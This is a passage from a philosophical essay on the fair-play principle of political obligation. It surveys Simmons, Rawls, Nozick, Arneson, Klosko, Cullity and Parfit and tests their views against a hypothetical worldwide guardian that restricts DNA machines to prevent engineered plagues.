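The principle of fair play appealed to philosophers who had given up on consent because it promised to cover almost everyone. Very few citizens have agreed to obey, but nearly all have benefited from other people's obedience, and it is at least plausible that they have accepted those benefits. Simmons says the principle also presents citizens as cooperating with one another, whereas consent theory presents them as their government's adversaries. But he notes that while everyone already agrees that promises bind, it is much less obvious that benefits do.

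### Must nearly everyone cooperate?

Simmons doubts that Rawls's second condition is necessary. He imagines a community that keeps up its water pressure by forbidding everyone to water their lawns in the evening, although half the members could water theirs without affecting the pressure. The plan is inefficient, but Simmons thinks a member who waters his lawn while the others hold back still treats them unfairly. When a scheme does need nearly everyone's cooperation, free riding is more dangerous, and perhaps worse for that reason, but not more unfair.

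The water case is also a counterexample to M. B. E. Smith's claim that failing to cooperate is unfair only when it deprives somebody else of a benefit, because nobody else in that case loses a benefit.

Simmons seems to be right, at least where it is impossible for everybody to water at once. If everybody could, the rule would achieve nothing, and nobody's restraint would produce a benefit for the others to repay. The original dyke example also supports him. It does not strictly meet Rawls's condition, since fifty contributors would still get 15 each for their 10, yet shirking there looks just as unfair as it would if the dyke needed all hundred. So our biologist cannot excuse herself by showing that guardian B would manage well without her, since her neighbours could say the same and they registered.

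### Must the whole scheme be just?

Simmons objects that Rawls never gave a good argument for the requirement of justice, even though hardly anyone wants to say that fairness obliges people to support an unjust regime. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that extorted promises do not bind and that unjust arrangements "are themselves a kind of extortion, even violence". Simmons replies that an extorted promise does not bind because the person did not make it freely, whereas people can freely take the benefits of an unjust institution.

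He then tries a better argument on Rawls's behalf, which is that perhaps nobody can have a duty to support an immoral purpose. But the members of a criminal gang seem to owe one another a fair share of the work because of what each has done for the rest, whether or not the gang's aims are good. Tosi answers that agreements raise the same puzzle. If a hitman takes his fee and then refuses to kill, some philosophers say that his client has no claim on him, and others say that the client has a claim but the duty not to murder easily outweighs it. We can give the same answer about the gang as we give about the hitman, so the gang poses no special problem for fair play.

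Perhaps the point is instead that it seems wrong to ask for a full contribution from people who get less than their fair share of the benefit. Simmons agrees, but this doesn't excuse those who do well out of the same scheme. He proposes instead that people should share the burdens in proportion to their benefits. Suppose the village builds its dyke so that each contribution is worth 0.5 to each of fifty favoured households and only 0.1 to each of the other fifty. If everyone pays 10, the favoured households each net 40 and the others break even. On Simmons's proposal, each favoured household would pay about 16.7 and each of the others about 3.3, which raises the same total.

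He admits that some burdens cannot be divided this way. For example, an heir in a region that guardian B protects badly cannot register a third of a machine.

A further difficulty is that people whom a scheme treats badly would apparently still owe it something. Simmons answers that they can refuse the benefits. That works for a tenants' association, but nobody under a worldwide guardian can refuse protection from a plague. If the heirs count as having accepted that protection, they need some version of Rawls's condition to release them when the order treats them unjustly. The condition need not be strict. Tosi reports that most defenders of fair play ask only for reasonable justice, so only large faults remove the duty. Rawls asks for no more justice than one can reasonably expect in the circumstances, but he insists that nobody can have an obligation to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of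 government". A guardian that answered to no one might well be one of these, however good it was at stopping plagues.

Tosi also limits which injustices count. A basketball team from a rich school can play fair against a team from a poor one even if the poor school has an uncomfortable bus, but the game would be unfair if one side had to shoot at a smaller hoop. By the same reasoning, inequalities unrelated to the guardian would not justify an heir's refusal to register her machine, but she might be justified in refusing if the inspectors visited only laboratories in poor countries.

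### Rawls changes his mind

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls gave up the thesis he had defended in 1964. He still accepted the principle of fairness, but now thought there was "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally". An obligation under the principle requires a voluntary act, and he could not say what act ordinary citizens had performed. He found it hard to explain how anyone voluntarily accepts a political system "into which we are born and begin our lives", and said Hume was right on this point.

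The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray had raised a related doubt in *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, his reply to the 1964 paper. He summarised Rawls as saying that people are obliged to play fair because they chose to accept the benefits of the legal order and intend to go on accepting them. Murray thought this account lacked the necessity that an obligation to obey the law ought to have. His doubt is understandable, since a duty that depends on a choice would not bind people who had chosen otherwise.

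Rawls's second reason was stability. In the book, he asks what principles people would agree on if they had to settle the terms of their society without knowing their own place in it. He argues that they would not make the duty to comply with just institutions depend on having accepted benefits. Such a condition would add nothing to their liberties, which his principles of justice already protect, and it would leave citizens unsure whether others had the duty or believed they had it. The government might then have to rely more on force. Rawls therefore based the ordinary citizen's duty on a natural duty to support just institutions.

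The argument from stability has some force for guardian B, which needs nearly everyone to comply. But it shows only that the heirs would be safer if they all had an unconditional duty. A reader who does not share Rawls's method may doubt that being useful is enough to make a duty exist. Rawls's first reason is harder to answer, and it applies to the heirs at least as well as to citizens, who can sometimes emigrate.

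Rawls thought that people who seek public office, or who are well placed and have used the system to advance their aims, still have obligations of fairness. He called this another sense of *noblesse oblige*. Under guardian B, these people might include the chief inspector and the owners of a company that grew rich selling approved DNA machines. Our biologist would join them if she took a job with the inspectors, but in running her small laboratory she has probably done little more than make a living under rules that already existed when she was born.

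## Can a benefit that nobody asked for create an obligation?

Hart's version of the principle of fair play avoids the difficulty that defeated Rawls, because it binds people who benefit whether or not they have accepted anything. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, thought this let people impose obligations on one another far too easily. He argued this in a few pages, mostly through examples involving neighbours, and defenders of fair play have been answering him ever since.

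### The loudspeakers, the broom and the book

Nozick imagines that you live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults, some of whom find a public address system and decide to entertain everybody with it. They post a list that assigns each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. Your neighbours do their part for 138 days, and then your day comes. Nozick thinks you surely don't have to take your turn, even though you have sometimes opened your window to listen and have laughed at some of the stories.

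The broadcasts may not be worth a day of your time. If each programme is worth a minute to you, 364 of them are worth about six hours. Nozick says that defenders of the principle must at least require that a person gain more than she gives up by doing her share. On his strict count, you give up more than you gain if there is anything you would rather do with that day, such as go hiking, than hear a year of broadcasts.

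Your neighbours may also value the programme far more than you do, even if you think it is just worth a day of your time. Nozick asks why the person who gains least should do as much as everybody else. Or you may want your neighbours to broadcast readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, in which case taking your turn would strengthen an arrangement that you are trying to change.

Nozick's most general objection would apply even if you gained a great deal and the shares were fair. If someone throws a good book into your house and then demands payment, you owe him nothing, even if you have no better use for the money. This is true even if he cannot afford to go on unless people pay, and his claim is weaker still if he throws books for exercise. A group has no more right to do this than one person has. If your neighbours take turns sweeping the street, you benefit whenever you walk down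 it, and Nozick asks whether you must "imagine dirt" to avoid being a free rider.

He also denies that benefiting from languages, institutions and customs created by "a long string of long-forgotten people" leaves anyone with a debt that present-day society can collect. An heir could likewise argue that she owes her contemporaries nothing for a guardian that the founders built and that now runs by itself. This seems right for guardian A, but under guardian B her neighbours are asking her to match their own restraint.

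### Adjusting each person's share

The complaints about burden and unequal benefit seem to be about the posted list of turns, which the neighbours could rewrite. Simmons suggests that someone who gets little from the broadcasts might owe an hour, while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half each. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, replies that a just scheme already divides its benefits and burdens fairly. He adds that a scheme can obligate people who would prefer another only if it is good enough, and that a scheme which blocks a significantly better one is harmful and creates no obligations.

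That last answer is awkward for a guardian, because its job probably includes preventing rival guardians. If the heirs learned how to build a much better one and the old guardian stopped them, then on Arneson's account they would owe the old scheme nothing. A guardian whose rules the heirs could amend would be in a stronger position, because they could improve it without replacing it.

Taylor (2021) makes the most detailed proposal about shares of the cost in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*. Joan and Roberta each get 10 units of benefit from public broadcasting and pay 5 in tax, but Roberta could have spent her 5 on hiking equipment that would have brought her 20. Taylor argues that her cost includes what she gives up, and that costs counted this way should be proportionate to benefits, so Roberta doesn't owe the full 5. He thinks that if each person's share reflects the alternatives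 she has lost, nobody can complain that she would have preferred a different scheme or none.

Under guardian B, the same rule could burden two heirs very unequally. A baker loses nothing when the guardian bans a line of research, but a biologist may lose ten years' work. Taylor's approach would suggest compensating the biologist, perhaps by taxing the baker. He designed it for goods that a just state need not supply, such as parks, and thinks other arguments already cover basic security. But a guardian might offer more safety than people strictly need, and Taylor says unintrusive surveillance against terrorism could leave everyone better off even above that minimum. Klosko objects that nobody can know how much each person values such goods. Taylor replies that governments can make reasonable estimates and offer a package varied enough to include something for everyone.

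Even if we could estimate perfectly how much people value a benefit, the thrown book example would still be an objection. You may value the book at exactly twice its price and still resent being billed for it. Taylor acknowledges this objection but sets it aside because it applies equally to the stricter versions of fair play that he is arguing against.

### Jones, Willie and the difference between receiving and accepting

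Simmons answers the book-thrower example by imagining that a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. He has benefited, but nobody would say he accepted the benefit. Nozick's examples all involve people like this, who are going about their business when others start a scheme around them. Simmons agrees that they owe nothing, but he thinks the principle of fair play, properly understood, binds only participants.

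An obvious reply is that if people become participants by agreeing to take part, fair play is only consent under another name. Simmons answers with another example from the same neighbourhood, where the tap water has turned yellow and tastes unpleasant. A majority votes to dig a public well. Jones votes against it and angrily announces that he'll have nothing to do with the scheme. Once the others have dug the well, he grows envious and takes some water every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Jones has not consented, yet he is plainly a free rider, and it seems right that he owes a share of the work because he made himself a participant by taking the water.

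On this account you accept a benefit if you try to get it and succeed, or if you take it "willingly and knowingly". The well water is what Simmons calls a readily available benefit, because you get it only if you fetch it. The broadcasts are an open benefit, because you can avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Police protection can be either kind. You might ask the police to watch your house while you are away, but their ordinary patrols make you safer whether you ask or not.

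We can usually tell whether someone has accepted a readily available benefit. But people receive open benefits without having to seek them, so whether a person accepts one depends on what she thinks. She must not regard the benefit as forced on her, she must think it worth what she has to give in return, and she must understand that it comes from other people's cooperation.

Willie's neighbours have a scheme for keeping the area beautiful and expect him to help at weekends. He enjoys the tidy gardens as much as anyone, but he values his free time more and says he would rather live somewhere ugly than join in. Most people would probably call him a free rider, though they are easier on another tenant, Oscar, who prefers crabgrass and gets nothing out of the scheme. Simmons thinks they are wrong about Willie. He compares Willie with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood all day and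 sees at least as much of the gardens. It would be laughable to demand that Sam spend his weekends weeding, and Willie has done no more than Sam to join the scheme.

### Why so few citizens are bound

This defends the principle against Nozick's stories, but makes it much less able to explain political obligation. The main benefits of government, such as defence and the rule of law, are open ones. Simmons observes that many citizens hardly notice these benefits and many others think they cost too much. Others believe they buy the benefits from the government with their taxes, and don't see them as the result of their fellow citizens' restraint. None of these people has accepted the benefits in his sense. He concludes that fair play binds at most very few citizens in very few states, and probably none.

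He also sees no important difference between having a scheme built up around you and being "dropped into" one at birth. The heirs are therefore in the position of Nozick's neighbour, except that the neighbour could close his windows or move. The heirs could neither accept guardian A's protection nor consent to it. Under guardian B they would know that they were protected, but they might well think of the protection as something the machine does for them, and that alone would mean they had not accepted it.

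Yet acceptance might be more common under guardian B than in an ordinary state. Willie has no obligation because he really would rather do without the gardens than pay for them. To avoid an obligation in the same way, our biologist would have to prefer facing engineered plagues to registering, and she probably doesn't. If she also knows that her safety depends on her neighbours' registrations, and doesn't resent that protection, she appears to have accepted the benefit by Simmons's test. The rule she breaks may still be a bad one, but she can't say that the scheme as a whole burdens her too much.

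In *Playing Fair*, Dagger (2018) rejects the pessimistic conclusion about citizens. He bases a general obligation to obey the law on fair play, and regards the political community as a cooperative practice. One argument for this view is that citizens are much more active than someone who overhears a broadcast. They sign contracts, sue one another, vote, and start businesses that would fail if other people ignored the law. Similarly, our biologist may order supplies from other laboratories and open the parcels without fear because inspectors have visited those laboratories. But it is hard to infer much from this, because active participation looks more like acceptance when a person could have stayed out. She has to earn a living somewhere, and every laboratory in the world is under the same guardian.

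### Heirs brought up to welcome the guardian

If acceptance depends on what people think, it matters how they came to think it. Klosko's *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* considers people who say they do not want a benefit they will get anyway. Beth will die without a new kidney, but she refuses one from a group whose members promise to donate organs to each other. The doctors sedate her and operate regardless. She owes the group nothing. But if Beth wants the kidney, knows the doctors will operate whatever she says, and refuses only to avoid the obligation, she does owe something, because her refusal was a trick.

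Refusing national defence is like the trick in one respect: you lose nothing by it, because the army will protect you anyway. Klosko therefore thinks that merely refusing should not release anyone from an obligation to support a good as important as defence. The person who refuses must be sincere and have reasonable grounds. He suggests asking how she would manage if refusing meant going without protection. Someone who plans to hold off an invasion with a pistol has no good answer, but a pacifist who would accept the consequences may have one.

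Sincerity alone is not enough, because people can come to believe what suits them. The philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person's prospects of getting something have shaped it, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Klosko is more interested in beliefs that change this way, such as those of people who deny climate change because accepting it would be uncomfortable. On his view, an heir who persuades herself that plagues are a myth because the inspectors annoy her would still have her obligation.

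Heirs could also be taught to accept the guardian's protection. Suppose schools teach children about the guardian's virtues from the age of five, and a girl grows up delighted with it. She takes its protection willingly and, as far as she can tell, knowingly, so she has accepted it by Simmons's test, while her sceptical brother has not. The founders could then create obligations through schooling, and the people most likely to escape them would be those the lessons failed to persuade. This is a serious difficulty for any view that makes obligation depend so heavily on attitudes. Puryear's defence of consent faced a similar problem with brainwashing.

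Klosko's demand for reasonable grounds helps here if we apply it to welcoming a benefit as well as refusing one. Most of what anyone values comes from upbringing, and a child who learns accurately what an engineered virus can do has not been tricked into wanting protection from it. The case is different if her teachers hid the guardian's mistakes or told her that no other arrangement was possible.

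In *Fairness, self-deception and political obligation*, Renzo (2013) asks whether someone who rejects a vital benefit would still reject it in the closest possible world in which a wish to ride free had not distorted her beliefs. We can turn this test round and ask whether the delighted heir would still welcome the guardian if her school had been honest. She would almost certainly still want to be safe from plagues. But she might not think the guardian's particular limit on the length of DNA strands was worth what she had to give up, and Simmons requires her to accept the benefit as worth its burdens. It may be hard, though, to say what someone whose whole education praised the guardian would otherwise have thought, and Renzo relies on the comparison only when the two worlds are sufficiently close.

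### Benefits that nobody can refuse

Arneson thinks it is a mistake to ask whether people have accepted a benefit when they have no choice about receiving it. In his example, bandits threaten the farmers of a valley, and the farmers take turns as sentries, which protects everyone who lives there. It makes no sense to ask whether one farmer has chosen to be safe, but he still ought to stand guard when his turn comes.

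Arneson agrees with Nozick about the book. The thrower could have asked first, and if he chose not to, the book is a gift. Arneson therefore limits the principle to non-excludable goods, where it is usually impractical to bargain with each person beforehand. The sentries cannot protect the valley and leave out one farm. Guardian B likewise could ask each heir for her agreement, but it would have to protect her whatever she answered.

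In reply to Simmons, Arneson separates acting wrongly from being to blame. If I take your car without permission, I wrong you even if I sincerely think it is mine. Similarly, someone with strange views about national defence may be a free rider without realising it. This distinction would make Willie's attitude much less important and avoid the trouble with schools, since the delighted heir and her sceptical brother would owe the same.

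David Estlund objects that people do not take advantage of others unless they take something. Arneson answers that "passive exploitation" exists. Suppose that during a robbery the cash register springs open and money lands in your lap. You did not seek it, but it would be wrong to keep it. The example shows that someone can act wrongly merely by keeping what comes to her. But the money belongs to the shopkeeper and you can give it back, whereas our biologist's safety never belonged to her neighbours and she cannot return it. They want her to register her machine, and the example does not explain why she owes them that.

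Another objection is that this is paternalistic. Christopher Wellman argues that each of us has a right to choose whether and how others benefit us. Arneson replies that making free riders contribute is for the sake of the people who cooperate, so it isn't paternalistic even if it is wrong. Renzo finds it peculiar to impose a benefit on people who don't want it and then justify making them contribute by the burden that would otherwise fall on those who do. His complaint seems fair when someone sincerely doesn't want the benefit, but few heirs would sincerely reject protection from plagues. Arneson suspects that the two sides may have reached a fundamental disagreement about goods that nobody can avoid.

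One of Arneson's qualifications could help our biologist. He thinks failing to contribute is not unfair when the contribution would do nobody any good, and gives the example of an inefficient scheme for rationing a town's water. Simmons judges a very similar case the other way. If her machine is harmless, she can say that registering it is a pointless sacrifice. The inspectors could reply that they don't know which machines are harmless until they have looked, and that a complete register makes the dangerous ones easier to find. Her registration would then do some good. If it did none, it seems that Arneson would excuse her, but that Simmons would not if she had accepted the benefits.

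### The elves and the fisherman

In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) tries to explain why some unrequested benefits create obligations and others do not. In one example, a man leaves his shoes outside his newly carpeted house, and enterprising elves repair them beautifully overnight and leave a bill. He does not have to pay. In another, pollution from fishing boats is damaging the catch in a lake. All the fishermen agree to stop polluting and help clean up the lake except one, who says he never asked for cleaner water and will carry on as before. Cullity thinks this fisherman is being unfair.

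To separate the cases, he asks what else people would have to treat as obligatory, in fairness, if they treated this demand as obligatory. If the elves could charge for their work, anyone could charge for any unsolicited service that was worth its price. Commerce would become hopelessly inefficient, and nearly everyone would be worse off. If the fisherman must do his part, people generally must make fair sacrifices to preserve a livelihood they share, and that is good for them. Local custom can change the answer. Suppose the man has moved to a town where people usually ask for repairs by leaving their shoes outside. He then owes the money even if he didn't know the custom, because people there can choose which repairs they get.

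Cullity adds that the person must gain overall, after subtracting her own contribution and any harm the others are responsible for, such as making the lake unsafe for swimming while cleaning it up. She also has an excuse if she refuses as a way of raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme. A biologist who publicly refuses to register because the inspectors are corrupt might therefore be acting fairly. Hiding her machine would not qualify, because it raises no objection.

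Whether Guardian B passes the test about further demands depends on how we describe the demand. It seems to pass if the demand is that people everywhere accept modest, fairly shared restrictions that prevent a catastrophe, since nearly all of them would be better off. But if any group could bind the whole world by building a protective machine and announcing rules, several groups might do so, and the heirs would face incompatible orders, which is the elves' problem on a much larger scale. To apply Cullity's principle, we would need a reason why this guardian may make demands and the next one may not.

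Cullity also responds to readers who don't share his view of the fisherman. They presumably agree that someone who rides a bus without paying is unfair, although he harms nobody. Cullity says that the fare-dodger gives himself a privilege by enjoying something that exists only because other people are willing to pay for it. The fisherman does that too. The fare-dodger takes his benefit deliberately, but that doesn't seem to be what makes him unfair. Intending to get the benefit can't make him unfair, since paying passengers intend that too. Nor can intending to get it free, because he might have boarded expecting to pay a conductor and changed his mind when none came.

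This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the fare-dodger's wrong lies entirely in his plans. An opponent might still say that it depends on whether he could have done without the benefit. Even the passenger who changes his mind can pay or get off at the next stop. The fisherman could perhaps avoid the benefit too, by finding another lake, but our biologist cannot, because there is no other planet to move to.

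### A wrong that gives nobody a claim

Even if it is unfair for the biologist to hide her machine, her neighbours may not have a right to her cooperation. McDermott (2004), in *Fair-Play Obligations*, assumes that people who benefit from others' efforts have a moral reason to reciprocate, at least sometimes. He denies that this reason comes from a right the providers have gained, and concludes that fair play cannot explain political obligation. As Parsons (2005), in *Fair-Play Obligations*, summarises the view, it may be wrong for a person not to contribute even though they have a right not to. Someone who eats at his friends' houses for years and never invites them back is behaving badly, but his friends have no right to demand a dinner.

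If McDermott is right, the neighbours may think less of the biologist, but they are not entitled to have her register. This would be a large change from Hart's account, and it would also limit what a guardian could do in their name. The guardian might still enter her laboratory because she could be endangering people, but not merely to collect what she owed the others.

Forcing people to comply would need a further argument in any case. Hart thought that if you owe someone an action, he may make you perform it. Nozick's counterexample is a cautious person who promises to do something only after the other party has promised not to force him, and so has an obligation that the other party may not enforce. Arneson, by contrast, holds that every moral obligation may in principle be enforced if the penalty is proportionate. Cullity argues that if the fishermen could enforce their own complaints,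 everybody else could too, so they should leave enforcement to the police. He does allow a coercive scheme that meets his conditions to use its prescribed methods, but says we would need an account of what people's autonomy is worth before we could show that they gain from such a scheme.

Renzo thinks that someone who sincerely rejects a benefit, however irrationally, has no obligation of fairness to pay for it. In his example, a government sells an antidote to a deadly virus through the water supply, and secretly gives it to Anna although she has refused it. On his view, she owes no share of the cost. But when a good is both vital and impossible to withhold, a government can't easily tell sincere refusals from self-serving ones. He concludes that it may treat people as if they had the obligation unless they offer plausible reasons for refusing. Some heirs would then be subject to inspection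 even though they owed nothing. Since Renzo allows this only because the government lacks information, a guardian that could reliably recognise sincere objectors would have less excuse for treating them this way.

### Unrequested benefits in law

English law has long been close to Nozick's view of the thrown book. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a man who had paid a premium that kept a life insurance policy from lapsing and wanted the money back out of the proceeds. Lord Justice Bowen stated the general rule that working or spending money to preserve someone else's property does not create a right to repayment.

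Legal systems that follow Roman law are more generous to the helpful neighbour. Under the rule on managing another's affairs, *negotiorum gestio*, someone who mends an absent owner's roof after a storm can usually recover his expenses if he acted in the owner's interest and not against his known wishes. Like Arneson's argument, the rule takes into account that nobody could ask beforehand. But it depends on what the owner would have wanted, and it generally covers the neighbour's costs but not a profit.

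The law of the sea goes further, and Bowen recognised it as an exception. Under the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, a rescuer who saves a ship or its cargo can claim a reward from the owners without any earlier agreement, unless the owner or master had expressly and reasonably forbidden the rescue. People whose lives he saves owe him nothing under the convention, although it allows national laws to differ. He may receive a share of the payment for saving the ship.

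So a shipowner may have to pay for the rescue of his ship, while a sailor pays nothing for the rescue of his life. This somewhat supports the view that an heir owes nothing to a guardian who saved her from a plague. But the sailor has only one rescuer, who isn't asking him to match a sacrifice that all the other sailors have made. When protection depends on shared sacrifice, governments rely on taxes and conscription, without asking whether each person wanted to be defended. Defenders of fair play were trying to justify that practice, so they cannot cite it as evidence that the heir owes her neighbours anything.

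## Does it make a difference that the benefit is survival?

Nozick's neighbours offer one another records, funny stories and a clean street, all of which people can easily live without. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, argues that this is why Nozick's examples persuade. It seems wrong to restrict someone's liberty to give him something he could easily do without, even if he gains more than he loses. Klosko expects readers to judge differently when nobody can do without the benefit.

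He calls broadcasts and clean streets discretionary goods. A presumptive good is one that we can presume everybody needs for an acceptable life, whatever else they happen to want. His list of these is short: physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. On his account, someone who receives a non-excludable good owes a share of the work, whether or not she has accepted the good, if three conditions hold:

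1. The good is worth what people must do to provide it.
2. It is a presumptive good.
3. The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

People may ordinarily decide whether to take on a sacrifice, but Klosko holds that an indispensable good overrides this right. He puts the burden of proof on the scheme's members, since the outsider never asked to join. He also accepts that other moral reasons can outweigh the obligation.

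### Massacre, smog and drought

Klosko tests the account on three imaginary territories. X is small, and the rulers of hostile territories around it have announced that they will massacre its people. The X-ites set up a defence much like Israel's, with compulsory military service for men and women and yearly reserve duty until a fairly advanced age. One man would rather not serve, and enough others do to keep him safe. In Y, car exhaust is making the air hard to breathe, at first only for people with weak lungs, so the inhabitants restrict driving and require everyone to modify their cars. In Z, a drought threatens the year's crop, on which everyone's livelihood depends, so the inhabitants stop watering lawns, washing cars and taking baths. Klosko says that anyone who ignores these rules while the others keep them is a free rider, even though the scheme arose around him without his choosing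 it.

This seems right, at least about X. Simmons's test would excuse the reluctant man if he thought the protection wasn't worth the burden, or if he never considered where it came from. It is hard to believe that his thoughts matter so much when his neighbours are standing guard.

But the case of X involves more than a large benefit. Suppose that an impassable river keeps the enemy out, so that X needs no army. The man's life depends on the river as much as it depended on the army, yet he owes nobody military service or anything else in return. So his neighbours' service, not the size of the benefit, creates his debt in the original case. The size of the benefit is the reply to his protest that nobody asked him. Klosko appears to agree, since he says that obligations of fairness are distinctive in stemming from other people's behaviour, although Simmons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of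 Philosophy reports, thinks the theory is a natural-duty theory in disguise.

Guardian A is like the river. Guardian B, which depends on the neighbours' restraint, is much more like the army.

### Melos and the Alamo

Klosko doesn't think people are obliged to join every defence against death. In a case he adapts from Thucydides, the people of Melos value their freedom above everything and face an Athenian force they cannot beat. If they resist and lose, the Athenians will probably kill them all. Klosko thinks no individual Melian would have to join a organised defence, because it would almost certainly fail. He says the same of the Alamo in 1836, writing that "[h]opeless causes require volunteers". A powerful Mexican army had surrounded the defenders and called on them to surrender, and their commander, Colonel Travis, offered anyone who wished to escape the chance to do so.

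In both cases people could have surrendered, which is part of why fighting was too great a burden. Nobody can surrender to an engineered plague. When the alternative is death, even a slim chance of survival may be worth a heavy burden, so a rather poor guardian could pass the test that the defence of Melos fails. However, Klosko also requires that the benefits obviously outweigh the burdens, and he thinks the obligation ends once the burdens come close to the benefits. If a guardian reduced the danger only slightly, its supporters would have trouble showing that the benefit was obvious.

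### Protection from extinction

A guardian that worked well would seem to supply the strongest possible presumptive good. People can sometimes lead acceptable lives under a foreign conqueror, and a pacifist may sincerely prefer that to having an army, but nobody can live at all after human extinction. The protection is also non-excludable. If national defence is important enough to override a person's right to choose, protection from extinction should be too.

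Yet some of what makes extinction terrible has nothing to do with the heir's own safety. Suppose the guardian prevents a disaster that would have happened 200 years after the heir's death. She may be very glad, but the guardian has protected other people. Under fair play, she owes a return for what she has received, which is safety during her own lifetime. Preventing the loss of all later generations may be the best reason to build a guardian, but it doesn't add to what she owes under fair play. For the same reason, an heir of eighty seems to receive less than an heir of twenty.

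People may also need a good without needing the particular supplier they have. In his later article on refusing benefits, Klosko says his argument assumes that people could not get the public goods they need without the state. A guardian's supporters would likewise have to assume that nothing else could keep people safe. If something else could, we need to decide what to compare the guardian with.

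### Better off than what?

In this invented example, each arrangement has a constant yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of surviving fifty years is therefore the yearly chance of survival raised to the fiftieth power. With no protection, the yearly risk is 1%, so the chance of surviving fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years |
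|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1% | 60.5% |
| Human-run alternative | 0.05% | 97.5% |
| Guardian | 0.01% | 99.5% |

The guardian raises an heir's chance of survival by 39 percentage points compared with no protection, and by 2 compared with the human-run alternative. If her obligation is proportional to her benefit, she owes about twenty times as much on the first comparison as on the second.

Two points is still a lot, about 160 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. But those 2 points have to justify only what the guardian demands beyond what the alternative would. Suppose both would register and inspect laboratories, and the only difference is that the heirs could vote to amend the human-run order's rules. The heirs would then get 37 points from registration and inspection under either arrangement, and would give up the vote for the last 2. They could reasonably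 disagree about whether that is worth it.

A defender of fair play could reply that a train ticket costs the same whether the passenger would otherwise have taken a slightly slower bus or walked all night. She owes a share of the cost of running the train. This seems right about how much she owes, so our biologist's share of the paperwork need not shrink because a human-run order was possible. But whether she owes anything still depends on what people would have without the scheme, because Klosko's first condition requires the scheme to be worth its burdens. In X, Y and Z the only alternative he mentions is disaster, so the question of a milder alternative doesn't come up.

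The philosopher Calvin Normore calls fairness "a powerfully conservative principle", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such critics point out that people who benefit from an existing practice might have benefited more from a different one. The encyclopedia replies that someone with a duty to do her part can still try to change the practice, perhaps even by civil disobedience. This is a good answer as long as change is possible. Arneson's exception for schemes that block a significantly better one doesn't settle this case, because people will disagree about whether a 97.5% chance of survival with a vote is better than a 99.5% chance without one.

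We could also compare life under the guardian with what would happen if it stopped today. Suppose that after a century of protection nobody remembers how to run the human alternative, and the yearly risk without the guardian has risen to 3%. The chance of surviving fifty years without it would be about 22%. The guardian would now add nearly 78 percentage points, twice as many as before, without protecting people any better. If people owed more for a larger benefit, an order could increase what they owe by making them helpless. It seems more reasonable to exclude from the comparison any danger the order itself has created, much as Klosko's independence condition does for promises.

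Patrick Durning, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, contrasts people who obey a law because it is the law with people who merely do what it says. If our biologist is just as safe when her neighbours register only because they fear the inspectors, their obedience as such has given her no benefit to return. But a neighbour who registers out of fear gives up as much as one who registers out of duty, so she could still owe it to him to register too, even if she didn't owe it to anyone to think of the rule as binding.

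### Heirs who would not otherwise exist

All these comparisons depend on how the same heir would have fared under a different arrangement. If the difference goes back to the founding, there may be no answer, because the heir might never have been born. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, claims that if a person had not been conceived within a month of the time he was in fact conceived, he would never have existed, because a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. A large change in policy affects whom people marry and when they have children. After one or two centuries, Parfit thinks, nobody living in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if "railways and motor cars had never been invented". A guardian would surely change people's lives at least as much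 as railways and cars did.

The problem usually comes up when people choose badly for their descendants. Suppose the founders build a harsh guardian when they could have built a gentle one. Two centuries later, people live hard lives that are still worth living, and none of them would have existed under the gentle guardian. The founders' choice was therefore not worse for any of them. Gosseries and Meyer's *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges* points out that this threatens the possibility of harming future people, if harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that some philosophers avoid the conclusion by arguing that a choice can be bad for someone without making her worse off.

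The same reasoning applies to benefits. An heir born two centuries after the founding is not better off than she would have been if the founders had done nothing, because she would not have existed. Even if the guardian saved humanity from extinction fifty years before her birth, it did not rescue her from anything, though it made a great difference to whether she would exist.

Her life might itself be the benefit. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that we can defensibly say that causing someone to exist can benefit him, though he thinks we can also defensibly deny it. If saving a person's life just after it started benefited him, Parfit sees no need to deny that starting it benefited him too. He admits that being caused to exist cannot be better for a person, since the alternative would not have been worse for him, but he thinks it may still be good for him. McMahan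 (2013) likewise points out that calling existence good for someone does not imply that never existing would have been bad for her.

Even if this is right, it is a poor basis for a duty of fair play. When the benefit is a person's whole life, almost any burden that leaves the life worth living will be worth bearing, so Klosko's first condition would exclude hardly anything. A cruel guardian would meet it nearly as easily as a kind one. People would also owe the duty to far too many others. Parfit holds that if causing someone to exist benefits her, it does so even when the act was only a remote but necessary part of the cause. Our biologist would then have received the same benefit from the inventors of the motor car and from a war during which her great-grandparents happened to meet, but nobody thinks she owes a fair share of anything to the people who fought it.

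The argument from fair play doesn't need existence to be a benefit, because it concerns what the biologist's neighbours are doing now. If they all stopped registering tomorrow, she would still exist but would be in more danger. This compares two futures for the same woman, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. The figures in the table apply to this argument if the fifty years begin today, but not if they begin at a founding two centuries ago. The human-run order that the founders might have built is also irrelevant to her own benefit, since it would have protected other people. An order that people now living could switch to is a fair comparison.

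### Dangers that nobody sees

In X the enemy rulers have announced their plans, in Y people have trouble breathing, and in Z there is a drought, so anyone can see the danger is real. But under a guardian that works, the heirs might never see a plague.

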